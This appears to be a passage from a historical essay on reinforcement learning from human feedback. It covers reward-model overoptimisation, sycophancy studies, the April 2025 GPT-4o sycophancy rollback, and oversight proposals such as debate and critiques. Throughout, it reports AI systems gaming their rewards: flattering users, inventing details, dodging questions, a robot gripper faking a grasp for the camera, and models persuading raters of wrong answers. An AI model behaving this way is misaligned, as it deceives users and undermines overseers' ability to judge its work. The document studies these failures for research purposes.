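The decline is harder to explain than the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise, and that both follow a bell curve. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true quality, then picking replies with a high proxy score improves true quality, on average, by 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the improvement in proxy score. The other 20% is noise that happened to favour the chosen replies. But a higher proxy score still means higher true quality on average, however far the search goes, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline.

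Gao and colleagues think quality falls because optimisation takes the policy to replies unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better among the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. They had seen such overlong answers in other experiments. They think b shrinks as proxies get larger because larger proxies are more robust on unfamiliar replies, while noise mostly affects a.

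This is the same problem as the false optimum in evolutionary design, and the paper-thin blade has the same fault as the overlong answer. Gao and colleagues contributed the measurement. They wrote that people had often observed the effect but had not measured it carefully, because human comparisons were so expensive. Their method combined a simulated judge, which robotics had used for a decade, with fitting smooth trends across model sizes, which language-model research had made popular. By a strict standard, the method is therefore a new combination of existing techniques. The regularity they found was still new, and more useful than a new part for the algorithm would have been.

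Gao and colleagues gave safety as one of their reasons for studying overoptimisation. They wanted to predict how far one can safely optimise against a learned model, and hoped that better theories of the effect would help avoid "dangerous misalignment of future AI systems". Of the work compared here, this is the clearest case of the safety motivation leading researchers to run a test they might otherwise have put off.

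The setup leaves out the errors real raters make when they prefer an answer that merely looks right. The gold reward is correct by definition, so a proxy can be wrong only about the gold reward.

### What later studies confirm and revise

Some later methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, but they overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues treated GPT-4's judgements as the truth and found that quality followed Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. So the rise and fall in quality looks robust, but the exact formula may be one of several that fit. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the effect and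 may have made it worse.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that it can begin during the first pass through the training data. The causes can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

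It is still unclear how quality depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect. It also defines overoptimisation more narrowly, as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

The newest results come from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026), which repeated the gold-reward experiment with three families of language models. It borrows terms from economics, treating the policy as a firm, the proxy as its regulator, and reward not backed by true quality as rent. The gold reward levelled off but did not fall, so this wasn't overoptimisation by the narrow definition, even though between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in proxy reward was rent. The plateau could also be the top of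 Gao and colleagues' curve, if training stopped before the decline.

How the policies exploited a proxy depended on what it rewarded. Neither proxy measured factual accuracy. One gave higher scores to confident details, and in 97% to 100% of tests, policies trained against it made up details about things that don't exist. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and its policies dodged factual questions 67% to 98% of the time. The average gold reward could hide both faults, because it had only stopped rising.

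Wang and colleagues also tested audits, in which a policy is penalised for unearned reward. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. That fits what Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, where regular feedback caught exploits early. Per audit, random checks worked as well as checks aimed at suspicious cases. Similarly, Ibarz and colleagues had dropped the 2017 system's rule for choosing questions because it did no better than random choice. The frequency of checks seems to matter more than how they are chosen.

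Researchers have also started to apply these ideas to the older problem of faulty learned environments. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use comparisons to repair a learned model of the environment, fitting it with the Bradley-Terry formula. They ask the judge which of two clips looks more physically realistic, because a person asked which agent solves the maze better may well choose one that walks through the wall and arrives first, and so reward the exploit. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 comparisons, aimed at the places where the model was least certain, raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%.

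## Did safety researchers treat the human judge differently?

Gao and colleagues could measure overoptimisation because their judge, the gold reward model, was right by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and researchers had planned for this well before 2017. They mostly assumed that a rater would make occasional mistakes, especially when two options were hard to tell apart. Safety researchers also worried that training could lead an agent to behaviour that reliably fools the person judging it.

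### Mistakes on close calls

The most careful early treatment of rater error came from the group behind APRIL. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, again had the software show one run at a time, which a user compared with the best run so far. Suppose the new run leads the old one by z in the user's hidden utility. The user then prefers the new run with probability

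P = (δ + z) / (2δ), for z between −δ and δ

The user never errs when one run leads the other by δ or more, so a larger δ means a less competent user. With δ at 1, the user picks the better run 75% of the time when the lead is 0.5, 95% of the time when it is 0.9, and always when it is 1 or more. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking the better run also rises with the lead but never reaches 100%.

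The software doesn't know δ. Akrour and colleagues let it differ from one answer to the next, because users change their minds and several people may take turns. They assumed that every value between 0 and a maximum, M, was equally likely. Averaging over those values gives

P = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M / |z|))

With M set to 1, a lead of 0.5 now gives 92%. The researchers chose M in advance, so the software allows for limited competence but does not estimate how reliable a particular person is.

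The test used a grid of 25 squares where half of all moves failed. A program played the user, with its competence set by a value M, and the software assumed a value that was either correct or too low. The results depended mostly on the simulated user's true competence. But at every level of competence, the user made more mistakes when the software assumed too low a value. Software that treats the answers as less reliable learns more slowly, so it keeps showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. A rater's error rate therefore depends partly on which runs the learner shows, although in this experiment that effect was an unintended result of slow learning.

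The grid took about 30 comparisons. Balancing a pole on a cart took 2, compared with about 15 for the earlier method of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, and riding a simulated bicycle took 15, compared with about 20. A real humanoid robot, the Nao, learned to reach a target pose after 10 comparisons in a simple version of the task and 24 in a harder one.

A majority vote reduces the effect of independent errors. If each rater picks the better of two runs 75% of the time, a majority of nine raters is right about 95% of the time. But if the worse run looks better than it is and 75% of raters prefer it, the majority of nine is wrong about 95% of the time, and adding raters makes the error more likely. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that their software could not distinguish a user whose preferences match their goal from one whose preferences are merely consistent.

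### A hand in front of the camera

*Programming by Feedback* ends with a proposal to teach a Nao robot to grasp a soft plastic glass. The robot has no touch sensors, so it would have to rely on its camera and the user's feedback. Akrour and colleagues expected the task to challenge the user too.

Three years later OpenAI described this kind of problem in its announcement of the 2017 work. A simulated robot meant to grasp objects had learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

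The robot could learn this without any notion of a rater. Some early clips probably happened to show the gripper overlapping the object on the screen. A person watching a flat picture would reasonably prefer those clips, so the reward model would learn to score them highly and the policy would produce more of them. This would happen even if the reward model copied the raters' preferences perfectly. Fresh comparisons ended the exploits that Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, but they don't help here, because the same people looking through the same camera would still prefer those clips.

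The white lines solved one case, and only after somebody had noticed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* leaves out this example and allows for human error only by assuming that raters answer at random a constant 10% of the time. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in a clip, which kept them from guessing about what happened off screen but meant that they judged by appearance alone. In 2017, then, the algorithm still used the older model of a rater who makes random mistakes, while the idea that a behavior could fool the rater appeared only as an anecdote in a blog post.

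### Summaries that raters liked too much

The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers found this worrying because nobody believed that the model wrote better summaries than people did.

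The researchers also tested their model, trained on 60,000 human comparisons, against a rule that copies the first three sentences of the text. Raters preferred the rule's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues couldn't detect the raters' preference for copying by having the same raters evaluate the final model. They called such evaluation "perilous", since it shows only that the model has learned to please the people who trained it. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

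### Flattery

A chatbot can also please its judge by agreeing with them. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted, as when a model accepts a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After a chatbot answered a factual question, they replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

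These models are long out of date, but the search for a cause is still relevant. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic had collected for training a helpful assistant, and had GPT-4 judge each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a weighted sum of the features with the logistic formula, much as the ranking researchers had done for web pages. This model predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

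Training can magnify a six-point preference for agreement. If raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, all else equal, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.24 higher than the other. Suppose that the starting model writes the two replies equally often and that β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1. The policy with the highest penalised reward then writes the agreeing reply about 92% of the time. Real replies differ in many ways at once, so this is closer to a worst case. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the model of human preferences used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that studies of where sycophancy occurs do not identify the mechanism behind it, and tries to characterise the amplification.

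Agreement is often the right response, however, and Sharma and colleagues' feature doesn't separate agreeing with a true belief from agreeing with a false one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, across three collections of human comparisons. Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in all three. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

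The exceptions depended on who was judging. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So people's liking for flattery is too simple an explanation of why raters teach it to models. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that rewarding even justified agreement may teach a model to associate agreeing with reward more broadly.

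People may be poorer judges of answers that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which involved discussing a real conflict from their own lives, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

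### Four days in April 2025

Chatbot users gave OpenAI a lot of this kind of feedback. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and had finished by the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

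The thumbs-up reward was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions.

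Those reactions could hardly have revealed the fault, since users had also supplied part of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had called this arrangement perilous, and here it was used on a far larger scale. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. A person can enjoy every reply in a conversation and still be worse off for the whole of it. OpenAI afterwards said that it would test for sycophancy before releases and allow concerns about behaviour to block one, even when the metrics looked good.

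### More convincing, no more correct

Flattery works on a rater's feelings, but a careful rater has a harder problem with a wrong answer that stands up to checking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such answers. One small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained each with reinforcement learning, then had people judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

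Training made people approve more outputs while correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often people approved wrong outputs on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
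| Questions, reward model fitted to judgements of such answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, and the students had to rely on those tests because the programs were harder to read. The students took slightly longer over the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

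A later check casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the question-answering task. The reward model was not given the passage, and the policy got such a short piece of it that the answer was missing in 86% to 88% of cases. A policy that can't find the answer, trained with a reward model that can't check it, can learn only to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the passage and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout training in the original setup.

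They reran one of the three settings and none of the human judging, and they don't dispute that optimising for approval creates a reason to mislead. They also report that the first author of the 2024 study defended the missing passage by pointing to earlier work whose judges didn't have the full text either. I still find their objection to the size of the effect persuasive, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it couldn't answer. But in real use, a rater who lacks the time or knowledge to check a long technical answer is in much the same position as the reward model without the full passage, or a person judging a grasp without depth cues.

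### Helping the judge

Sharma and colleagues concluded that training should go beyond unaided ratings from non-experts. The researchers behind the 2017 system and their colleagues had made two proposals for doing so in 2018. Ziegler and colleagues cited both in 2019 and gave another reason for moving to text, which was that an agent that can use language can help a person judge it.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. A rater would need days to read and compare two novels, but one assistant could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar, and a third could trace how the characters develop. People can judge a plot summary more easily than a novel, so they can train the assistants with ordinary comparisons and then use them to help train the novel-writing system. If a plot summary is too hard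 to judge, people can train further assistants to help judge it. The scheme assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, and that small errors don't build up along the chain of assistants.

The nearest large test is from 2021, when Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had covered the whole book. Raters could judge each step without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

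Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a system argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The system trains by playing against itself. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. If an argument has three steps, each of which rests on three smaller steps, and so on for ten levels, it has 59,049 steps at the bottom, too many for the judge to check. But if the opponent must name the step it disputes at each level, the judge has to check only one of those bottom steps. In a toy experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw six pixels in all. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

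The argument for debate fails if neither debater can find the faulty step. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that is wrong somewhere, and an honest one may know it is wrong but be unable to say where.

Tests of debate with human judges have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading short arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard questions about a passage under time pressure. In 2023 Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and judges who could not read the passage. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% with no help. Training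 the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse for a model with no opponent.

In these tests the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, and they could quote it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker language models as judges, found that debate helped with such questions but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information and less ability. Christiano's worry was closer to the second case. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change made judgements 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

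Developers can use critiques more easily, since a critique is just a model's list of faults in an answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed that raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries, including flaws that people had planted to mislead the raters. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors for 63% of naturally occurring bugs. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with it reported fewer of these than the model alone.

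A critic can also mislead a rater, so its criticisms must be judged too. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that few researchers apart from Saunders and colleagues had tested these aids on errors subtle enough to mislead. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the judge had improved.

### Pages built to win clicks

Ranking researchers had encountered misled judges long before safety researchers did. Once search engines and social networks began learning from clicks, publishers had a reason to write headlines that exaggerated what was on the page. Web spam specialists began holding workshops on "adversarial" information retrieval in 2005, and in 2007 Radlinski wrote about malicious clicks, which people make to push a page up the ranking.

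Facebook's response to misleading headlines in 2014 resembles OpenAI's in 2025. In a survey, people had said 80% of the time that they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article, but they clicked on headlines that didn't. Facebook began to consider how long people spent on a page after clicking, and whether they discussed or shared it. In effect, it collected a second judgement from the same people after they had read the article.

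The two cases match closely on the central point that a signal people give freely becomes unreliable once something optimises for it, and that the remedy is to look for a better-informed signal. They differ in who does the optimising. A publisher who writes a misleading headline acts deliberately and from outside the ranking system, whose developers try to stop them. In RLHF, the developer's own training process finds what misleads the rater, even if nobody intends it. Applying an old worry about publishers to the system being trained is a new combination by the standards set out at the start.

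Debate also draws on older work. Irving and colleagues built on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. Ranking research doesn't seem to have needed anything like debate. People who click on a misleading headline usually find out within seconds and leave, and the search engine can record how quickly they left. But a person who accepts a wrong reading of a long contract may not find out for years, far too late for a training run to learn from the mistake.

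## Would the method have appeared without the safety motivation?

The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017 and published three anonymous reviews, two of which questioned its novelty. One reviewer wrote that the paper applied existing systems to much larger problems, and called the method a trivial extension "without any major difficulties". Another found it too close to earlier preference-based reinforcement learning, naming the 2016 algorithm of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, and hesitated to accept a paper whose main step was to use a neural network and move to Atari and simulated robots. The third recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, and expected the paper to get a lot of attention.

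The two sceptics didn't really dispute Christiano and colleagues' claim of a gain in scale, only how much that gain was worth. None of the three reviewers mentioned safety. They judged the work as reinforcement learning, so the safety argument probably did little to get it published.

The claim "without any major difficulties" is harder to accept. Agents could fail at Pong when their reward models learned only from early play, and training was less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano remembered that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought the approach impractical. He and the reviewer may both have described the field correctly, since an idea can look impractical until somebody tries it and trivial afterwards.

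The favourable reviewer could not tell whether the two clips in a pair started from different states. Comparing clips with different starting states has the best claim to be new among the system's parts, but no reviewer gave the paper credit for it. The favourable reviewer also suspected that people judge how promising a situation looks, as well as the reward already earned. In Pong, for example, a rater may prefer the clip in which the paddle is moving to meet the ball, even if nobody scores in either clip. This could explain why agents sometimes learned more from human answers than from the true reward. It can't explain why they sometimes also learned more from a program's answers, because the program counted only reward. The reviewer who cited Wirth found that result highly unexpected and the paper's explanation unsatisfying. The extra explanations in the conference version may be a response.

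If the step was as small as the sceptics thought, somebody else would probably have taken it soon. Deep networks first learned Atari games from pixels in 2013, so the step had been possible for less than four years when Christiano and colleagues took it. They cited six papers from 2016 and 2017 that had scaled up related methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning and imitation. Learning from preferences looks like an obvious next method to scale up.

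### Driving and bowling

In July 2017 Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia, at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a method that learned how a simulated car should drive from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Their motivation was practical, because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or give one a numerical score. Like the APRIL researchers, they calculated which question would be most informative. But their reward was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, and a planner chose the car's movements, so the method used neither a deep network nor reinforcement learning.

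The driving paper appeared a month after the Atari results, too soon to have been a response to them. But it doesn't clearly show what researchers would have done without worries about safety, because Dragan belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016 to study how to give machines the right objectives. Christiano and colleagues cite an earlier paper she co-wrote on that problem.

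*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the Atari experiments. The team worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, and included Peter Stone, who had helped invent TAMER in 2009. They wanted fast training, and replaced TAMER's linear model of the trainer's approval with a deep network that worked from pixels.

Warnell and colleagues tested their method on the Atari game Bowling, where ordinary deep reinforcement learning reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. To learn from very little feedback, they first trained a network to compress the game's screens, 51,200 numbers at a time, into 100 numbers, using random play and no human judgement. Nine people then each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 feedback signals. The software applied each signal to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier,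 and kept reusing old signals. After seven minutes the average agent played better than the average trainer, and six of the nine trainers ended with an agent that beat them.

Within four months of the 2017 paper, another group, Warnell and colleagues, had fitted a deep network to human judgements of Atari play. They had read the paper, and pointed out that their own method needed a few thousand steps of play on a laptop, while the 2017 method needed about ten million in a simulator. But TAMER was eight years old and a deep version was its natural next step, so they would very likely have built it anyway. Their system didn't use comparisons, the trainer had to watch live, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted approval. They tested only Bowling, which may suit an agent that doesn't plan ahead because a throw shows its result within seconds.

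### Translations and summaries

Researchers in machine translation had their own reason to learn from human judgements, which was cost. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and Facebook was already asking users to rate its translations from one to five stars. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". They published in July 2017, about four years before that phrase became the usual name of the method. ("Bandit" means that the system finds out how good its one attempt was, but not what a better one would have been.)

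They trained the translator with advantage actor-critic, the algorithm behind the 2017 Atari agents, but had no reward model to fill in missing judgements. Every translation therefore needed its own rating, and the German training set alone had about 167,000 sentences. A program supplied the ratings by scoring each translation against a reference and then distorting the score to imitate people, who use coarse scales, disagree with one another and, if they aren't experts, may be harsher or kinder than experts. In data from real raters, a translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person. The 2017 system modelled human error in less detail, as a constant 10% of random answers. Under realistic settings, the distortions did the translator little harm.

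An earlier project had collected 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from shoppers for about 70,000 translated product titles, but the system learned nothing useful from them. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suspected that the shoppers' ratings were unreliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2018, they had university students judge 800 translations, then fitted one neural reward model to five-point ratings and another to comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The model fitted to ratings followed translation quality more closely. Training the translator against it raised the BLEU score by more than one point on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with reference translations.

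Kreutzer and colleagues' method has the main parts of RLHF for text: human judgements, a neural reward model and reinforcement learning on that model's scores. They cited the 2017 paper, so they didn't arrive at the design independently, but they were trying to solve a translation problem.

Summarisation researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Wirth and Fürnkranz also worked, took a similar path. In 2018 Yang Gao, Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych trained a summariser on users' choices between pairs of summaries. They called their method APRIL, the same name as the 2012 robotics algorithm. In September 2019 all three co-authored Böhm's paper on learned rewards for summaries, which came out about two weeks before Ziegler and colleagues published their work on language models. Böhm's group wanted a better reward because human judges often rated summaries with high ROUGE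 scores poorly, and did not mention long-term risks in explaining the project.

Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models in the same year and, like Ziegler's group, penalized drift from the starting model. Instead of using raters, they computed rewards from signs in people's conversations with a chatbot, such as the sentiment of the replies. They wanted to learn from a fixed collection of conversations because gathering new ones is expensive and because developers need to test a model before it talks to people. The second reason is an ordinary safety concern that would apply to any product.

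| Work | Stated reason | Form of judgement | Learned reward model | How the system used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues (2017) | People can't easily demonstrate or score some driving | Comparisons by people | Linear | Planning |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2017) | Cheaper data for translation | Simulated ratings | None | Reinforcement learning directly on ratings |
| Warnell and colleagues (2017) | Faster training | Live approval by people | Deep network | Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval |
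| Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) | Cheaper data for translation | Ratings and comparisons by people | Neural networks | Reinforcement learning |
| Jaques and colleagues (2019) | Learning from existing conversations | Signs in people's replies | None | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting |
| Böhm and colleagues (2019) | ROUGE is a poor guide to quality | Ratings by people | Neural network | Reinforcement learning |

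Apart from Sadigh's driving study and Yang Gao's summariser, these researchers mostly worked with ratings. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, translation researchers wrote in 2020 that others had "advertised" comparisons for text without evaluating their reliability. This is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who had checked how often their contractors agreed with the researchers (77% of the time). But the complaint suggests that translation researchers, left to develop the method themselves, might well have built it around five-point scales.

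The two projects also differed in size. Böhm's group used ratings of 2,500 summaries that other researchers had already collected, while Ziegler's team paid for up to 60,000 comparisons per task and started from a much larger language model. Researchers without a safety purpose had the method's components by the autumn of 2019, but none of them had both a powerful language model and a reason to spend that much on raters.

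### Did the other laboratories need an example?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the comments beneath it, Christiano wrote that it became "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have adopted RLHF, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. He had never thought that it would go undone. Safety researchers worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he thought others would have done so once it did. He gave the example of John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist at OpenAI whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano expected that Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good anyway.

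A commenter named Oliver disagreed. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline since GPT-3. He made an exception for Anthropic, but refused to count it because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Nor did he accept Schulman as an example, since he thought that Schulman too had worked on the method partly for safety. He wanted to see RLHF teams in organisations with no ties to Christiano's. Christiano answered that Schulman mainly wanted to make useful things. (In August 2024 Schulman left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment. This fits Oliver's view somewhat better, though it says little about Schulman's reasons years earlier.)

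Oliver put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so competitors had nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind, however, did have a pipeline. In 2022 it used human preferences and reinforcement learning to train GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations, and Sparrow, a dialogue system. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models, had moved to DeepMind and worked on both systems. No major laboratory passes Oliver's test before ChatGPT.

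Google had used part of the method in LaMDA, a dialogue model it described in January 2022. People judged the model's replies, and Google trained the model to predict those judgements. The model then generated several replies at a time, discarded those with a low predicted safety score and picked the best of the rest, without any reinforcement learning. Christiano thought the most likely world without RLHF was one in which such "hackier" alternatives worked just as well, and LaMDA may show what that world would have looked like.

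In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Casper and colleagues listed Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the leading chatbots that relied on RLHF. Christiano's prediction that companies would adopt the method once it was profitable therefore holds up. But Google and Meta could read OpenAI's published recipe and had just watched a competitor succeed with it. Their quick copying shows that they could do the engineering, but we still don't know how long they would have taken to decide it was worth doing without OpenAI's example.

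The two also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI had sold access to two closely related models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It had trained the older one to imitate the model outputs that reviewers rated highest, and the newer one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better, and thought that ChatGPT's reception owed more to its free and simple chat interface. Another commenter had found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the older model. Comparing the two davinci models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The imitation method also needed people to judge a model's outputs, so without RLHF, developers might still have trained models on human feedback, only without the reward model.

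Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a further test in February 2023, when it became hostile to some users. Oliver considered Sydney a commercial failure built with the next best technology after RLHF. But the idea that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another commenter's guess. Someone else replied that Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF had not, which suggests poor training, but not necessarily a lack of RLHF.

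Oliver and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought this unreasonable until he learned that Oliver was counting all spending on AI, some $200 to $500 billion a year. The $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total, an estimate Christiano was probably happy to accept. He guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both delay estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

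By Christiano's account, he and Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the GPT models, built a prototype of RLHF on an older kind of language model in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to complete a proper version in the first half of 2018, and later judged his schedule about two and a half times too optimistic. Irving's team finished its first project in 2019. A commercial team with no other reason to persist might reasonably have dropped the idea after the prototype and returned to it when stronger models made it easier. Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research also did not work well at GPT-3's level and started to work afterwards.

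Without the safety motivation, the method therefore seems more likely to have been delayed by a few years than never used. Böhm's group had the basic pipeline in 2019, and GPT-3 provided a suitable model in 2020. Someone still had to persuade a company to pay for the human judgements. Without OpenAI's papers, that might not have happened until somebody released a popular chatbot and found that training by imitation was not enough to control it.

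### How historians of RLHF describe its descent

Published histories trace the method to quite different fields. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to the preference-based reinforcement learning of 2011, with an older branch of systems that learned from human rewards or advice. They treat semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Christiano and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed in 2016, as a separate idea that complements learning from preferences, and they find the term rare in recent papers. Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's authors, also co-wrote the 2012 paper that compared chemotherapy treatments by preference, so the history is partly a participant's account.

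Casper and colleagues trace the method back to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can infer what people want from what they choose. They credit the 2017 paper with popularising, rather than inventing, today's standard method and with turning deep reinforcement-learning researchers towards human feedback. The record supports this. Warnell's group and Kreutzer's group both cited the paper within a year, though each already had its own project.

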